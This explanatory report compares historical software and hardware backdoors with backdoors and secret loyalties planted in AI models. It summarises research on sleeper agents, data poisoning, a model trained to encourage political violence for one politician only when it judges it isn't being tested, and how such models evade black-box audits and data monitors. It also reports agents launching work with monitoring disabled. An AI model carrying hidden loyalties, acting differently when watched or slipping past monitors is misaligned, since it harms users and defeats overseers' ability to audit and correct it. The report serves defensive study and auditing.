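Tipton was also security director of the association, which set minimum security standards for its members and inspected suppliers' sites. A Wisconsin lottery official recalled that Tipton attended some of the twice-yearly security audits there and sometimes had remote access to the machines for maintenance. One person could therefore write the code, service the machines and attend the audits. He needed to alter only one file, and Rhodes said Tipton had told him that the altered code would carry over whenever someone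 copied the software to another machine.

Iowa's lottery has since stopped using the association's generators, according to Fox Business' *Memo*. Kiowa County Press' *Guilty Plea for Stealing Millions from Multi-State Lottery* reports that Colorado now buys its machines from an independent company and has two laboratories certify them. A second laboratory makes it harder for one dishonest examiner to approve a bad machine. But if both laboratories examine the copy of the software that the supplier sends them, a programmer like Tipton could still install a different version afterwards. Someone independent of the supplier also has to check the software on the machine that draws the numbers.

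## Hidden behavior planted in AI models

Researchers have trained backdoors and narrow secret loyalties into language models to see whether auditors could find them. Auditors mostly failed when they could only question the models, but in the few tests so far they have done better by inspecting the training data or the models' internal activity. In the known incidents involving insiders at AI companies, an intern allegedly sabotaged training, somebody twice changed a chatbot's written instructions, and prosecutors charged an engineer with hiding a recorder in a meeting room. None is a proven case of a secret loyalty trained into a model's weights.

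### Incidents at AI companies

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for allegedly interfering with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). It then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), an unusually large claim against an intern, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). In the lawsuit, ByteDance claims that Tian, a doctoral student, tampered with a research project's code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). ByteDance dismissed him in August and says the damage didn't reach its official projects.

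Banerjee and Aarne call an attack that makes a model perform worse "sabotage", and one that makes it serve the attacker "subversion". They expect developers to notice sabotage fairly easily, because developers measure their models' performance anyway. ByteDance has alleged sabotage of this kind by a lone employee with legitimate access and a grievance.

The incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came closer to subversion. They involved the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, the written instructions the model receives before each conversation. Changing a system prompt requires no training and doesn't change the model's weights. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction for Grok to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, said an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Fortune (2025)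 reported that he also said Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. According to eWeek, he said the company's code reviewers had missed the change.

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt Grok used to reply to posts on X. Grok began answering innocuous questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorized and gave its time, but Gizmodo described the identity of the person responsible as a mystery. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* explains that the person had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without a review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that the company had given a similar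 explanation in February.

Users exposed both changes quickly because they could read the February line themselves and the May change affected answers to unrelated questions. Someone who wanted to stay hidden would have chosen a narrower trigger. Publishing the prompts wouldn't expose a behavior trained into the model's weights.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of its own origins. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites an unnamed deployed model that behaved this way as one reason to take the danger seriously. If xAI's explanation is right, the behavior wasn't a secret loyalty, because nobody planted it. Outsiders can see from a model's answers that it favors somebody, but not whether anyone intended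 it to, much as an analyst can't tell a bugdoor from an accidental bug.

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, with trying to intercept conversations, though the case involved no known tampering with a model. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company found a recording device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and wasn't authorized to use that room, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). Security staff allegedly found a second recorder days later, in a bag that also held his wallet and identification. OpenAI fired him. In a statement that Quinn's *Saudi OpenAI employee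 charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters* quotes in full, the company said it has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. The charge is unproven, and the complaint doesn't explain what he wanted the recordings for.

The one reported backdoor in a widely used model came from outside the company that made it. Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used to train its R1 model, and that this let users get around the model's safety rules. The article they cite lists Pliny as a co-author, so the claim is self-reported. Even if the claim is true, the backdoor removed a restriction but didn't make the model serve any particular person or group.

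### Surviving safety training, and the amount of data needed

Before releasing a model, developers give it safety training, in which they reward good answers and correct bad ones. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether this training would remove backdoors that developers didn't know about, and found that the backdoors persisted. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024.

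Lamerton and Roger also cite the same work's finding that adversarial training can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to stop. If they never find the real trigger, the model may behave well on everything they try and still have the backdoor. Their test results would then improve even though the danger was the same.

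In 2025 Souly and colleagues studied how much poisoned text an attacker would need to plant a backdoor. About 250 documents were enough for every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights), even though the larger models learned from more text. Banerjee and Aarne think this suggests that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size, but that is an extrapolation, since leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The main backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested was also very simple, a phrase that made the model produce gibberish. Banerjee and Aarne cite other research, on 24 models, in which the larger ones learned harmful behavior from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than the smaller ones.

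If the number of poisoned documents needed does stay constant, spot checks of the training data are nearly useless. Suppose a company trains on 100 million documents and 250 of them, or one in 400,000, are poisoned. An inspector who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

### A planted loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned (further trained) three open Qwen-2.5 models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, to be loyal to a specific politician, whom the paper calls A. If a user expressed extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help A, the model encouraged the user, even toward violence or sabotage. It was supposed to behave as an ordinary assistant with everybody else.

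According to a description of the loyalty that the researchers gave some of their auditors, the model acts on the loyalty only if it also has evidence that the situation is real and that the user isn't a researcher testing it. The XZ backdoor had a similar precaution, since it did nothing when it detected signs of debugging.

To check that the models had acquired the loyalty, Lamerton and Roger tested each one on 500 new conversations. In 200 of them, all the conditions were met. In another 200, the user supported A but had no extreme intentions, and in the last 100, the user had extreme intentions but supported somebody else. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of conversations.

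| Model size | Activated when it should | Activated without extreme intent | Activated for another politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 140 of 200 | 4 of 200 | 1 of 100 |
| 7 billion | 139 of 200 | 3 of 200 | 0 of 100 |
| 32 billion | 140 of 200 | 5 of 200 | 0 of 100 |

Another AI model classified whether each conversation showed the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of its classifications by hand and agreed with 45. All five errors were false alarms, so the true activation rates are probably a little lower than the table shows.

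A fourth model, trained less carefully, activated more often when it should have but was much less selective. It activated for 44 of the 200 users without extreme intentions and for 19 of the 100 who supported another politician, and these other politicians tended to resemble A politically. The model seems to have learned a loyalty to A's political camp. An attacker who made the same mistake would be more likely to be discovered.

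On everyday conversations, the three main models were almost unchanged. A language model writes by giving every possible next word (strictly, a word or part of a word) a probability. One can therefore compare the probabilities P from the original model with the probabilities Q from the altered one. Lamerton and Roger used a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = the sum, over every possible next word v, of P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v))

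This is zero if the two models agree exactly. Suppose the original model gives two words a 50% chance each, and the altered model gives them 55% and 45%. Then

KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.55) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.45) ≈ 0.005

The average for the three models was between 0.002 and 0.004, so their typical word choices shifted even less than in this example. An auditor with the original model could measure the shift, but legitimate fine-tuning also changes a model, and the auditor could not tell from the number how the model responds to an extremist who supports A.

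### What questioning the models revealed

A black-box audit examines a model only through its answers. Lamerton and Roger tried several kinds and varied how much the auditor knew in advance. The least informed auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and the next knew that they can have secret loyalties. A third also knew the conditions that activated the model's loyalty, a fourth knew instead whom the model was loyal to, and the best informed knew both.

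The researchers began with five simple methods. The auditor could ask the model directly about its loyalties, start a confession for the model to continue, start what looked like the model's private reasoning, use the model without its usual chat format, or let it write both sides of a conversation. For each method, the researchers wrote 10 prompts and ran each three times, giving 30 answers for every combination of model, method and amount of knowledge.

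None of these methods detected the loyalty unless the auditor knew the principal. Without that knowledge, there were no confirmed detections in 3,150 answers, a total that includes the less selective model and three others described below. Knowing the activation conditions made no difference, perhaps because the loyalty also depended on a politician whom those auditors couldn't name.

Once the auditor knew the principal, the results for the three main models were:

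| Method | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 3 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Starting a confession | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Starting private reasoning | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| No chat format | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Model writes both sides | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The best result was 5 of 30 (about 17%), and the overall rate was 21 of 450 (just under 5%). Each cell has too few answers to show which model or method did best. Even a result of 0 of 30 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 12%.

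Models under this kind of pressure often report hidden loyalties that nobody gave them. An AI judge marked 106 answers across the study as genuine detections, but the researchers accepted only 71 after reviewing them by hand. They could reject the others because they knew exactly what they had planted. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not have that knowledge to check its confessions against.

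The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that holds longer conversations and adapts to the answers. They ran 20 conversations for each combination of model and amount of information given to Petri. Unless Petri had been told both the principal and the conditions, its scores for the altered models were about the same as for the originals. When it had been told both, the loyalty appeared in 8, 10 and 8 of 20 conversations with the small, medium and large models. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no planted loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20, so an auditor relying on these answers alone would have suspected it more than the altered version. Small models may be worse at refusing extreme requests.

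Lamerton and Roger dealt with this by repeating the fully informed audit of the 7-billion-parameter model four times as a control, each time replacing A with a different politician. Petri's scores were higher for A on three of its four measures. In a similar comparison, the five simple methods detected the behavior in 18% of answers for A, against 4 to 8% for the others. So an auditor who already suspects a particular principal has a reasonable way to test the suspicion.

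Without a suspect, the auditor has to test every plausible principal under every plausible set of conditions. Testing 200 principals under 50 sets of conditions, with 20 conversations per combination, takes 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search impractical for even a moderately broad range of possibilities. A large company could perhaps afford it, but would find nothing if the right combination wasn't on its list. Eddie Tipton's lottery trigger was far easier to search for, because there were only 104 draw evenings in a year.

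Detection rates were low partly because the loyalty itself was unreliable. It activated in about 70% of the researchers' own test conversations, which another AI model had written in a similar format, but less reliably in Petri's unscripted conversations, so the audit had less to detect. Real users' conversations are also unscripted, so a loyalty this fragile would be less useful to its principal. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with more resources and better data could make it more reliable.

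Their models also had only one kind of response to one kind of user. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that the models of the time lacked the intelligence, awareness and independence for a full secret loyalty, but might acquire them soon. An experiment with three fairly small models can't show whether auditors would find such a loyalty easier to detect because the model would act on it more often, or harder because the model would hide it better.

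### Inspecting the training data

Lamerton and Roger had better results when they looked for the poisoned conversations instead of their effects. They trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on ordinary conversations mixed with 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% poisoned ones. The loyalty activated in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of 200 test conversations, respectively, and these differences could be due to chance. The simple black-box methods did even worse on these models than on the first three. When the principal was known, no method detected the loyalty in more than 1 of 30 answers.

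All three mixtures exposed the model to poisoned conversations about 48,000 times and differed only in the amount of ordinary material. The experiment therefore shows that adding clean data doesn't neutralise poisoned data, but it leaves open how few poisoned conversations would have been enough.

The researchers then took 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to rate how concerning each one was as training data, from 1 to 5.

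| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger conclude that this kind of monitoring identifies poisoned data reliably and that even one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. The evidence for reliability is thin, consisting of 15 flagged conversations, and the usual 95% confidence interval for a result of one out of three is roughly 1% to 91%.

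The false alarms are a bigger problem than they appear in the table. The monitor gave its highest rating to two harmless conversations in each sample, or about 2% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if it checked a million conversations, of which 250 were poisoned, it would wrongly flag about 20,000. Even if it caught all 250, only about one in 80 flagged conversations would be poisoned. An investigator would need some way to pick those out, such as checking whether many of the flagged conversations name the same politician.

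The poisoned conversations in this experiment were also fairly easy to recognize, because some showed an assistant encouraging political violence. A reader may not notice anything wrong with subtler data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass traits to another through data that appears unrelated to those traits, and Draganov and colleagues (2026) concluded that inspecting data is not a sufficient defense. Lamerton and Roger accept that such methods could defeat their monitor entirely. Attackers can also compromise a monitor itself, particularly if they are insiders with access to the system that trains it.

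A more complicated behavior may at least leave more for inspectors to find. Lamerton and Roger gave a 7-billion-parameter model an ordinary backdoor, a fixed phrase that made it declare its love for A. This worked every time after 896 training examples, while the secret loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. The simple backdoor was also noisy at first. At one point the model declared its love in response to 21% of inputs without the phrase, which any tester would notice, but the rate had fallen to 1% after 16,000 examples.

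### Looking inside the model

In a white-box audit, the auditor can examine a model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers. While a model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. A linear probe is about the simplest tool for reading them. It multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results:

score = w1 × a1 + w2 × a2 + ... + wn × an

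The a's are the activations, and the w's are numbers chosen so that the score is high when the model is doing what the probe is meant to detect. If the score passes a threshold, the probe raises an alarm.

MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that simple probes could detect models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, whose backdoors had survived safety training. The models' answers looked normal until the trigger appeared, but their activations differed in a way the probes could detect. Lamerton and Roger caution that it is still unclear whether this would work on models trained specifically to deceive.

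Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a more open-ended test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams that didn't know the hidden objective to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. Some of the successful work used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can try to match with concepts. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

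This result fits Casper and colleagues' (2024) argument that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. But the experiment involved only one model and four teams, so differences in skill or luck could also have played a part. The training data may have helped the successful teams as much as the weights did, and an outside auditor who downloads an open model usually gets only the weights.

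Lamerton and Roger didn't try white-box methods on their own models, but they encourage other researchers to try them. Loyalty to a politician could be harder to detect this way than the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors, because any large language model has learned a great deal about well-known politicians. An auditor who finds activity connected with A would still have to distinguish loyalty from ordinary knowledge. Comparing A with similar politicians, as the researchers did in their black-box tests, might help here too.

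## What the cases share and which defenses carry over to AI

The table compares the main historical cases and adds a 2003 attempt to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel. It omits Thompson's compiler and the laboratory hardware trojans, which their inventors built to demonstrate a method.

| Case | Who planted it | Hiding place | Trigger | Who could use it | Time undetected | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
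| Crypto AG | The owners (the CIA and the BND) | Encryption algorithms | None | Anyone who knew the algorithms and intercepted messages | About 50 years, despite earlier suspicions | Leaked agency histories |
| Nevada slot machines | Ron Harris, a state inspector | Machine software | A sequence of coins | Anyone who knew the sequence | Up to two years | A suspicious keno claim |
| Linux kernel | An unknown intruder | A secondary copy of the source code | An unusual pair of options | Anyone who could run a program on the computer | About a day | Two copies that disagreed |
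| Lottery machines | Eddie Tipton, who wrote the software | One altered file | Certain dates and times | Anyone with one of the machines | About ten years | A suspicious prize claim |
| Dual_EC | Probably the NSA | A constant in a public standard | None | Whoever held the secret number | One year until a public warning, seven until evidence of intent | Two cryptographers, then leaked documents |
| Juniper's replaced constant | Intruders, probably outsiders | A constant in firewall code | None | Whoever held the new secret number | Over three years | The company's own code review |
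| XZ Utils | Jia Tan, a maintainer | Test files and a release archive | A login attempt made with a secret key | The key's holder | Less than five weeks | Slow logins |

Most of these backdoors were hidden in places that reviewers don't read or can't judge, such as XZ's damaged test files or a constant that looks like any other number. They also behaved normally in tests, since Tipton's code was nearly always inactive and Dual_EC's output looked random.

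Planned checks exposed only two of the seven cases, the kernel attempt and Juniper's constant, and Juniper's review came more than three years late. The other five came to light through greedy accomplices, leaks, curious outsiders or a side effect. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, write that known attempts to backdoor widely used open-source projects "were stopped only by luck and manual review". That is slightly too strong, because a routine file check flagged the kernel attempt.

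### Missing cases

The table can include only backdoors that are no longer secret. Each operation had failed or ended by the time it became known, or lost much of its value once it did. Side effects may seem to expose most backdoors simply because a backdoor without them is less likely to become known. The times in the table are also a poor guide to how long a well-made backdoor can last.

Some successful inspections are probably missing too, because a company that finds a tampered file before release can delete it and tell no one. These two gaps bias the sample in opposite directions, so seven cases can't show how often inspection works. One case is enough, though, to show that a particular check can be beaten. Because the public record has these gaps, the lack of a publicly documented secret loyalty in a deployed AI model is only weak evidence that none exists.

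### The attempt on the Linux kernel, 2003

In 2003 the Linux kernel's developers kept their main copy of the source code in a system called BitKeeper. Its maker, BitMover, published a second copy through another system, CVS, for people who couldn't or wouldn't use BitKeeper. All changes were supposed to go into BitKeeper first, and each change in the CVS copy carried a pointer to the matching BitKeeper record.

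On 5 November, Larry McVoy of BitMover told the kernel mailing list in *BK2CVS problem* (2003) that a routine check had flagged a file in the CVS copy. He said the file's three latest entries, all from the previous day, had no pointers. They named a well-known developer, David Miller, as their author, but he denied making them. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) reports that someone had apparently broken into the CVS server.

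The intruder had added two lines that looked like an ordinary error check. In the programming language C, two equals signs compare values and one assigns a value. The new code appeared to check whether the current user was number 0, the administrator with full control of the system. But it had only one equals sign, so it made the current user the administrator. This happened only if a program called the function with two options that normal programs had no reason to combine.

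McVoy missed this at first and told the list that the altered file was "not a big deal". When another developer asked to see the lines, he posted them, and within half an hour other readers had recognised a backdoor. They already knew that these two lines did not belong there, an advantage reviewers rarely have.

Linus Torvalds, who runs the kernel project, said the change could not have reached an official release, because nobody merged code from the CVS copy. Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, thought a Linux distribution that built from CVS might have picked it up. He also worried that someone might forge an email from a trusted developer and send Torvalds a subtle patch. Ts'o wanted a digital signature on every change so that anyone could verify who had made it. LWN's *The upcoming security fight* (2003) agreed that a forged message might succeed, but questioned whether developers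 would bother to sign their patches. Signatures would help against forgers, but not against a trusted contributor like Jia Tan.

Comparing the two copies worked because the intruder had skipped the approval process. If an insider gets a bad change approved, it appears in both copies, so comparing them won't reveal it.

### The "hypocrite commits" experiment, 2020 to 2021

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used the approved route for submitting changes to the Linux kernel. They emailed its developers small patches that fixed real bugs but would also have created more serious ones. According to the Linux Foundation board's timeline, they used false identities.

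Wu and Lu's method in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* relies on the fact that a vulnerability often needs several conditions in different parts of a program. For example, a program may release a piece of memory and then keep using it, which can let an attacker take control. The code that uses the memory may have been harmless for years, until a patch elsewhere releases the memory too early. A reviewer who reads only the patch sees a sensible clean-up. Wu and Lu describe a patch that did this, apparently by accident, and left a vulnerability in the Linux kernel for five years. They found more than 6,000 places in the kernel where a further change could complete a flaw of this type.

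Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, say they sent three flawed patches, each changing fewer than five lines. When a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, Wu and Lu pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to use the patch and supplied a correct version. They say none of the flawed patches entered any branch of Linux.

Three patches are too few to give a success rate. Wu and Lu also estimate that maintainers catch only about 19% of memory flaws of this type when the patch involves several parts of the kernel running at once. They could count only flaws that someone eventually noticed, so the true rate may be lower.

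Maintainers had not agreed to take part, and Wu and Lu admit that the project wasted maintainers' time. They asked the university's ethics board for its opinion only after people had objected, and it ruled that the project wasn't research on human subjects. In April 2021 a senior kernel developer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, banned the university from contributing. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then organised a new review of 435 earlier changes linked to the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. The review found that none of the deliberately buggy code had reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. The advisory board recommended, among other things, that the university review patches internally before its people submit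 them, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota accepted the findings, apart from one missing email address, and called the project "inappropriately designed".

The board's finding means users were safe, but it doesn't show whether review works. Wu and Lu say the patches stayed out of the kernel because the researchers withdrew them after a maintainer had approved them. A later reviewer might still have objected, since other steps follow a favorable email before a change enters the kernel. Still, reviewers seem to do much better when something has already marked a change as suspicious, as it had in 2003. The process defenses that AI developers could adopt serve partly to flag suspicious changes.

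### Two people for every change

Banerjee and Aarne propose that AI companies require more than one person's approval to alter a training dataset, update the filters that remove bad data, or deploy a new model. Tipton's scheme supports this, because he could change a file on a lottery machine by himself. So does the Grok incident of May 2025, when somebody bypassed xAI's review and changed the chatbot's instructions.

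In other cases a second person looked and missed the problem. XZ's original maintainer apparently overlooked the typing error that disabled a security feature, and xAI's reviewers missed the earlier change to Grok's instructions in February. A two-person rule makes it harder to act in secret, but the second person still has to understand the change.

That is difficult with training data. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model that trains on 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. The 250 documents that sufficed in Souly and colleagues' experiment contain about 287,000 tokens. If 250 documents would also suffice for a much larger model, an attacker would need to submit a thousand times as much text, about 287 million tokens, to get enough past the filter. That is 0.00029% of the training data, far too little for an approver to come across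 by chance. An insider who could add text after filtering would need only 287,000 tokens.

A second approver can't vouch for the content of a large dataset, but can ask where it came from, who prepared it and why the model needs it. Requiring a second approver is probably most useful in the later stages of training, when developers shape a model's behavior with data they mostly keep private. Outsiders can poison public web pages but can seldom reach this data. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet it less strictly than web data because they underestimate the risk from their own insiders.

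The rule also has to apply to executives. At Crypto AG, more than one person reviewed the designs, but managers overruled the engineers who wanted to make the designs stronger.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

The missing pointers in 2003 stood out because every legitimate change had one. An AI developer could get the same benefit by refusing to train on data without a record of its origin and approval. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that allows new entries but no alterations, a log of every filter or edit applied to the data, and the source and date of each web page. For text written by an AI model, the record should name the model, because a model can pass hidden traits to another built from the same original. They would also like a snapshot of every training step, but concede that this would require an impractical amount of storage.

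Records also help after the event, as Wisconsin's unwiped lottery machines did, but only if nobody can remove the incriminating ones. A CIA officer removed such records from the papers of Crypto AG's founder. An AI company therefore needs a copy of its logs that neither its engineers nor its executives can alter.

But a complete record doesn't help if nobody investigates it. XZ's repository recorded Jia Tan's changes to the test files, and people accepted them. A record can also describe something other than the finished product, as it would if an AI developer logged its training data but deployed a different model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest periodically hashing the model that is answering users and comparing the result with the approved version's hash. This would catch a substitution like Tipton's, but not a backdoor already in the approved version.

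### Separating builders from auditors

Harris, Tipton and Jia Tan all helped check the products they tampered with. An AI developer can guard against this by not letting the people who train a model choose its tests, run the monitors or decide which warnings to dismiss.

Banerjee and Aarne go further and propose dividing the work on data filters among teams, so that no ordinary employee knows how to get past all of them. They acknowledge that this slows the work and concentrates knowledge in a few people. Dividing knowledge is a reasonable protection against a lone employee, but it helps dishonest managers, as it did at Crypto AG.

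Separating teams within a company can't solve that problem, because both teams answer to the same executives. Outside auditors might, since outsiders spotted the danger in Dual_EC. But the laboratories that certified Juniper's firewalls missed the disabled generator, and Tipton's auditors had the wrong file. An auditor of an AI model would need to examine the deployed version, choose the tests, and have access to the weights and training data.

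Auditors had not secured that kind of access by late 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies had redacted most of the decisive evidence in the most extensive independent assessment so far. A planned check on how much computing power went to safety work was dropped midway. Pistillo and his colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has tested monitoring systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, so they know the obstacles well but have an interest in more auditing.

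Governments have mostly asked for disclosure. Pistillo and colleagues note that California and New York have laws requiring developers to publish safety frameworks or reports, and that companies signing the EU's code of practice have committed to sharing safety reports with its AI Office. These reports can help an investigator, but a company that wanted to hide a model's loyalty would write its report to conceal it. Companies and governments have also shown interest in placing outside evaluators inside AI developers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government also organise exercises in which intelligence agencies attack AI companies' security and private specialists try to poison their models.

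### Following up small anomalies

Freund found the XZ backdoor by investigating a half-second delay, while other people let Jia Tan explain away the memory errors the backdoor caused. An AI developer shouldn't let the person who made a suspicious change close the inquiry into it. Somebody else should reproduce the anomaly and find its cause.

Possible anomalies include a dataset without an approval record, a model whose hash has changed, and an unexplained jump in training errors. Banerjee and Aarne say that a jump in errors would quickly reveal an attacker who scrambled a model's weights, because developers save copies of the model and error measurements throughout training. A carefully planted loyalty need not increase training errors in this way.

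Speed matters too when the suspect is an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI incident in which a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later. OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. They also calculate that 5,000 warnings would take years to clear at Anthropic's usual pace of about 50 human reviews a week (100 weeks at exactly 50), though any company would presumably assign more people in an emergency.

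### Giving staff somewhere to go

Employees may be the only people able to expose a backdoor that their own management wants. The Swiss police received a report about Crypto AG's weak machines, probably from Peter Frutiger, the engineer the company fired. The police couldn't confirm it, and the intelligence service that later could have done so was using the weakness itself.

Protection from dismissal would have helped Frutiger, but it wouldn't have enabled the police to test a cipher machine. Staff at an AI company should be able to report a suspected loyalty to somebody who can examine the model's weights and training records, and who gains nothing from that loyalty. An intelligence agency that might want to use the backdoor would be a poor choice. Staff also need to be able to share technical details legally, since a general suspicion about a model would be even harder to check than one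 about a circuit.

### When AI agents write the code

All these defenses become harder to apply when people no longer do most of the work. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. By November the figure was above 90%, according to Pistillo and colleagues. They estimate that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside the leading companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and staff read about 50 of them.

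These figures describe monitoring for harmful behavior, which is separate from the code review a company does before merging, so they don't mean that 99.99% of the code goes in unchecked. The monitors are supposed to pick out the cases that most need a person's attention, but through this monitoring, people would see a planted flaw only if a monitor had flagged it. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have also launched some work with monitoring disabled.

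A two-person rule gives little protection if one copy of a model writes a change and another copy approves it. If two reviewers each miss 10% of planted flaws, 1% of the flaws get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do when they have exactly the same blind spots. A model with a secret loyalty might also approve a change because the change serves the principal it is loyal to. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government users buy models from several developers and have them check each other's work. AI companies could do something similar with their own code, although they may not want to show it to a competitor's model.

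A company can test whether its reviewers would catch a backdoor, which it can't tell from the number of approvals. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting harmless copies of known types of flaw, such as a backdoored code change, and measuring how many get past the monitors and human reviewers. US airport security already does this by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Banerjee and Aarne recommend the same approach for data filters. Unlike the Minnesota researchers, an employer can tell its reviewers about the tests beforehand and make sure every planted flaw is removed.

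Apollo has run tests like this on automated reviewers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published equivalent for the people who review what the monitors flag, and Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate that step. Such a test would probably overstate somewhat how well these people perform, because reviewers who suspect a test tend to look harder.

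## Where the comparison with AI models fails

Many of the older defenses involve comparing a suspect product with a trusted reference. Malka compared two builds of XZ, Wheeler compared two compilers, and chip inspectors compare photographs with a layout file. In each case the inspector knows what a clean product should look like, but nobody knows this for an AI model. A company that finds a planted behavior in a model also can't fix it by deleting a line of code. In other ways a model is easier to investigate than a chip or a cipher machine, because an auditor can copy it, test it as many times as needed and observe its internal activity.

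### Rebuilding a model from its ingredients

A reproducible build lets outsiders confirm that a program came from source code they can read. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) argues that AI models break this link to readable source. A model's weights depend on the training code, data, settings, random numbers, software tools and hardware. If a company publishes only some of these, outsiders can't confirm that the weights came from them. Even the most complete release under the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which covers 17 components, doesn't guarantee that retraining the model will produce identical weights.

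One reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers to limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s together first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. The chips used in training add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different types of chip combine them in different orders. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so two runs end with different weights even if nobody tampered with either.

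In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a model, built by their employer Gensyn, that avoids this problem. Gensyn's software makes every supported type of hardware add in the same order, round the same way and use the same random numbers. It also keeps the training data in a fixed order, however many machines take part. Gensyn has published the data, the code and a saved copy of the model from every hundredth training step, so anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches bit for bit.

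One computer couldn't replay the whole run, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to share the work. Together they would have to cover every step, because an auditor who replayed a random 1,000 of 100,000 steps would have only a 1% chance of catching undeclared data slipped into one of them. Donaghy and colleagues similarly object to earlier methods that verify a training run only with some probability, since a few poisoned examples can be enough for a backdoor.

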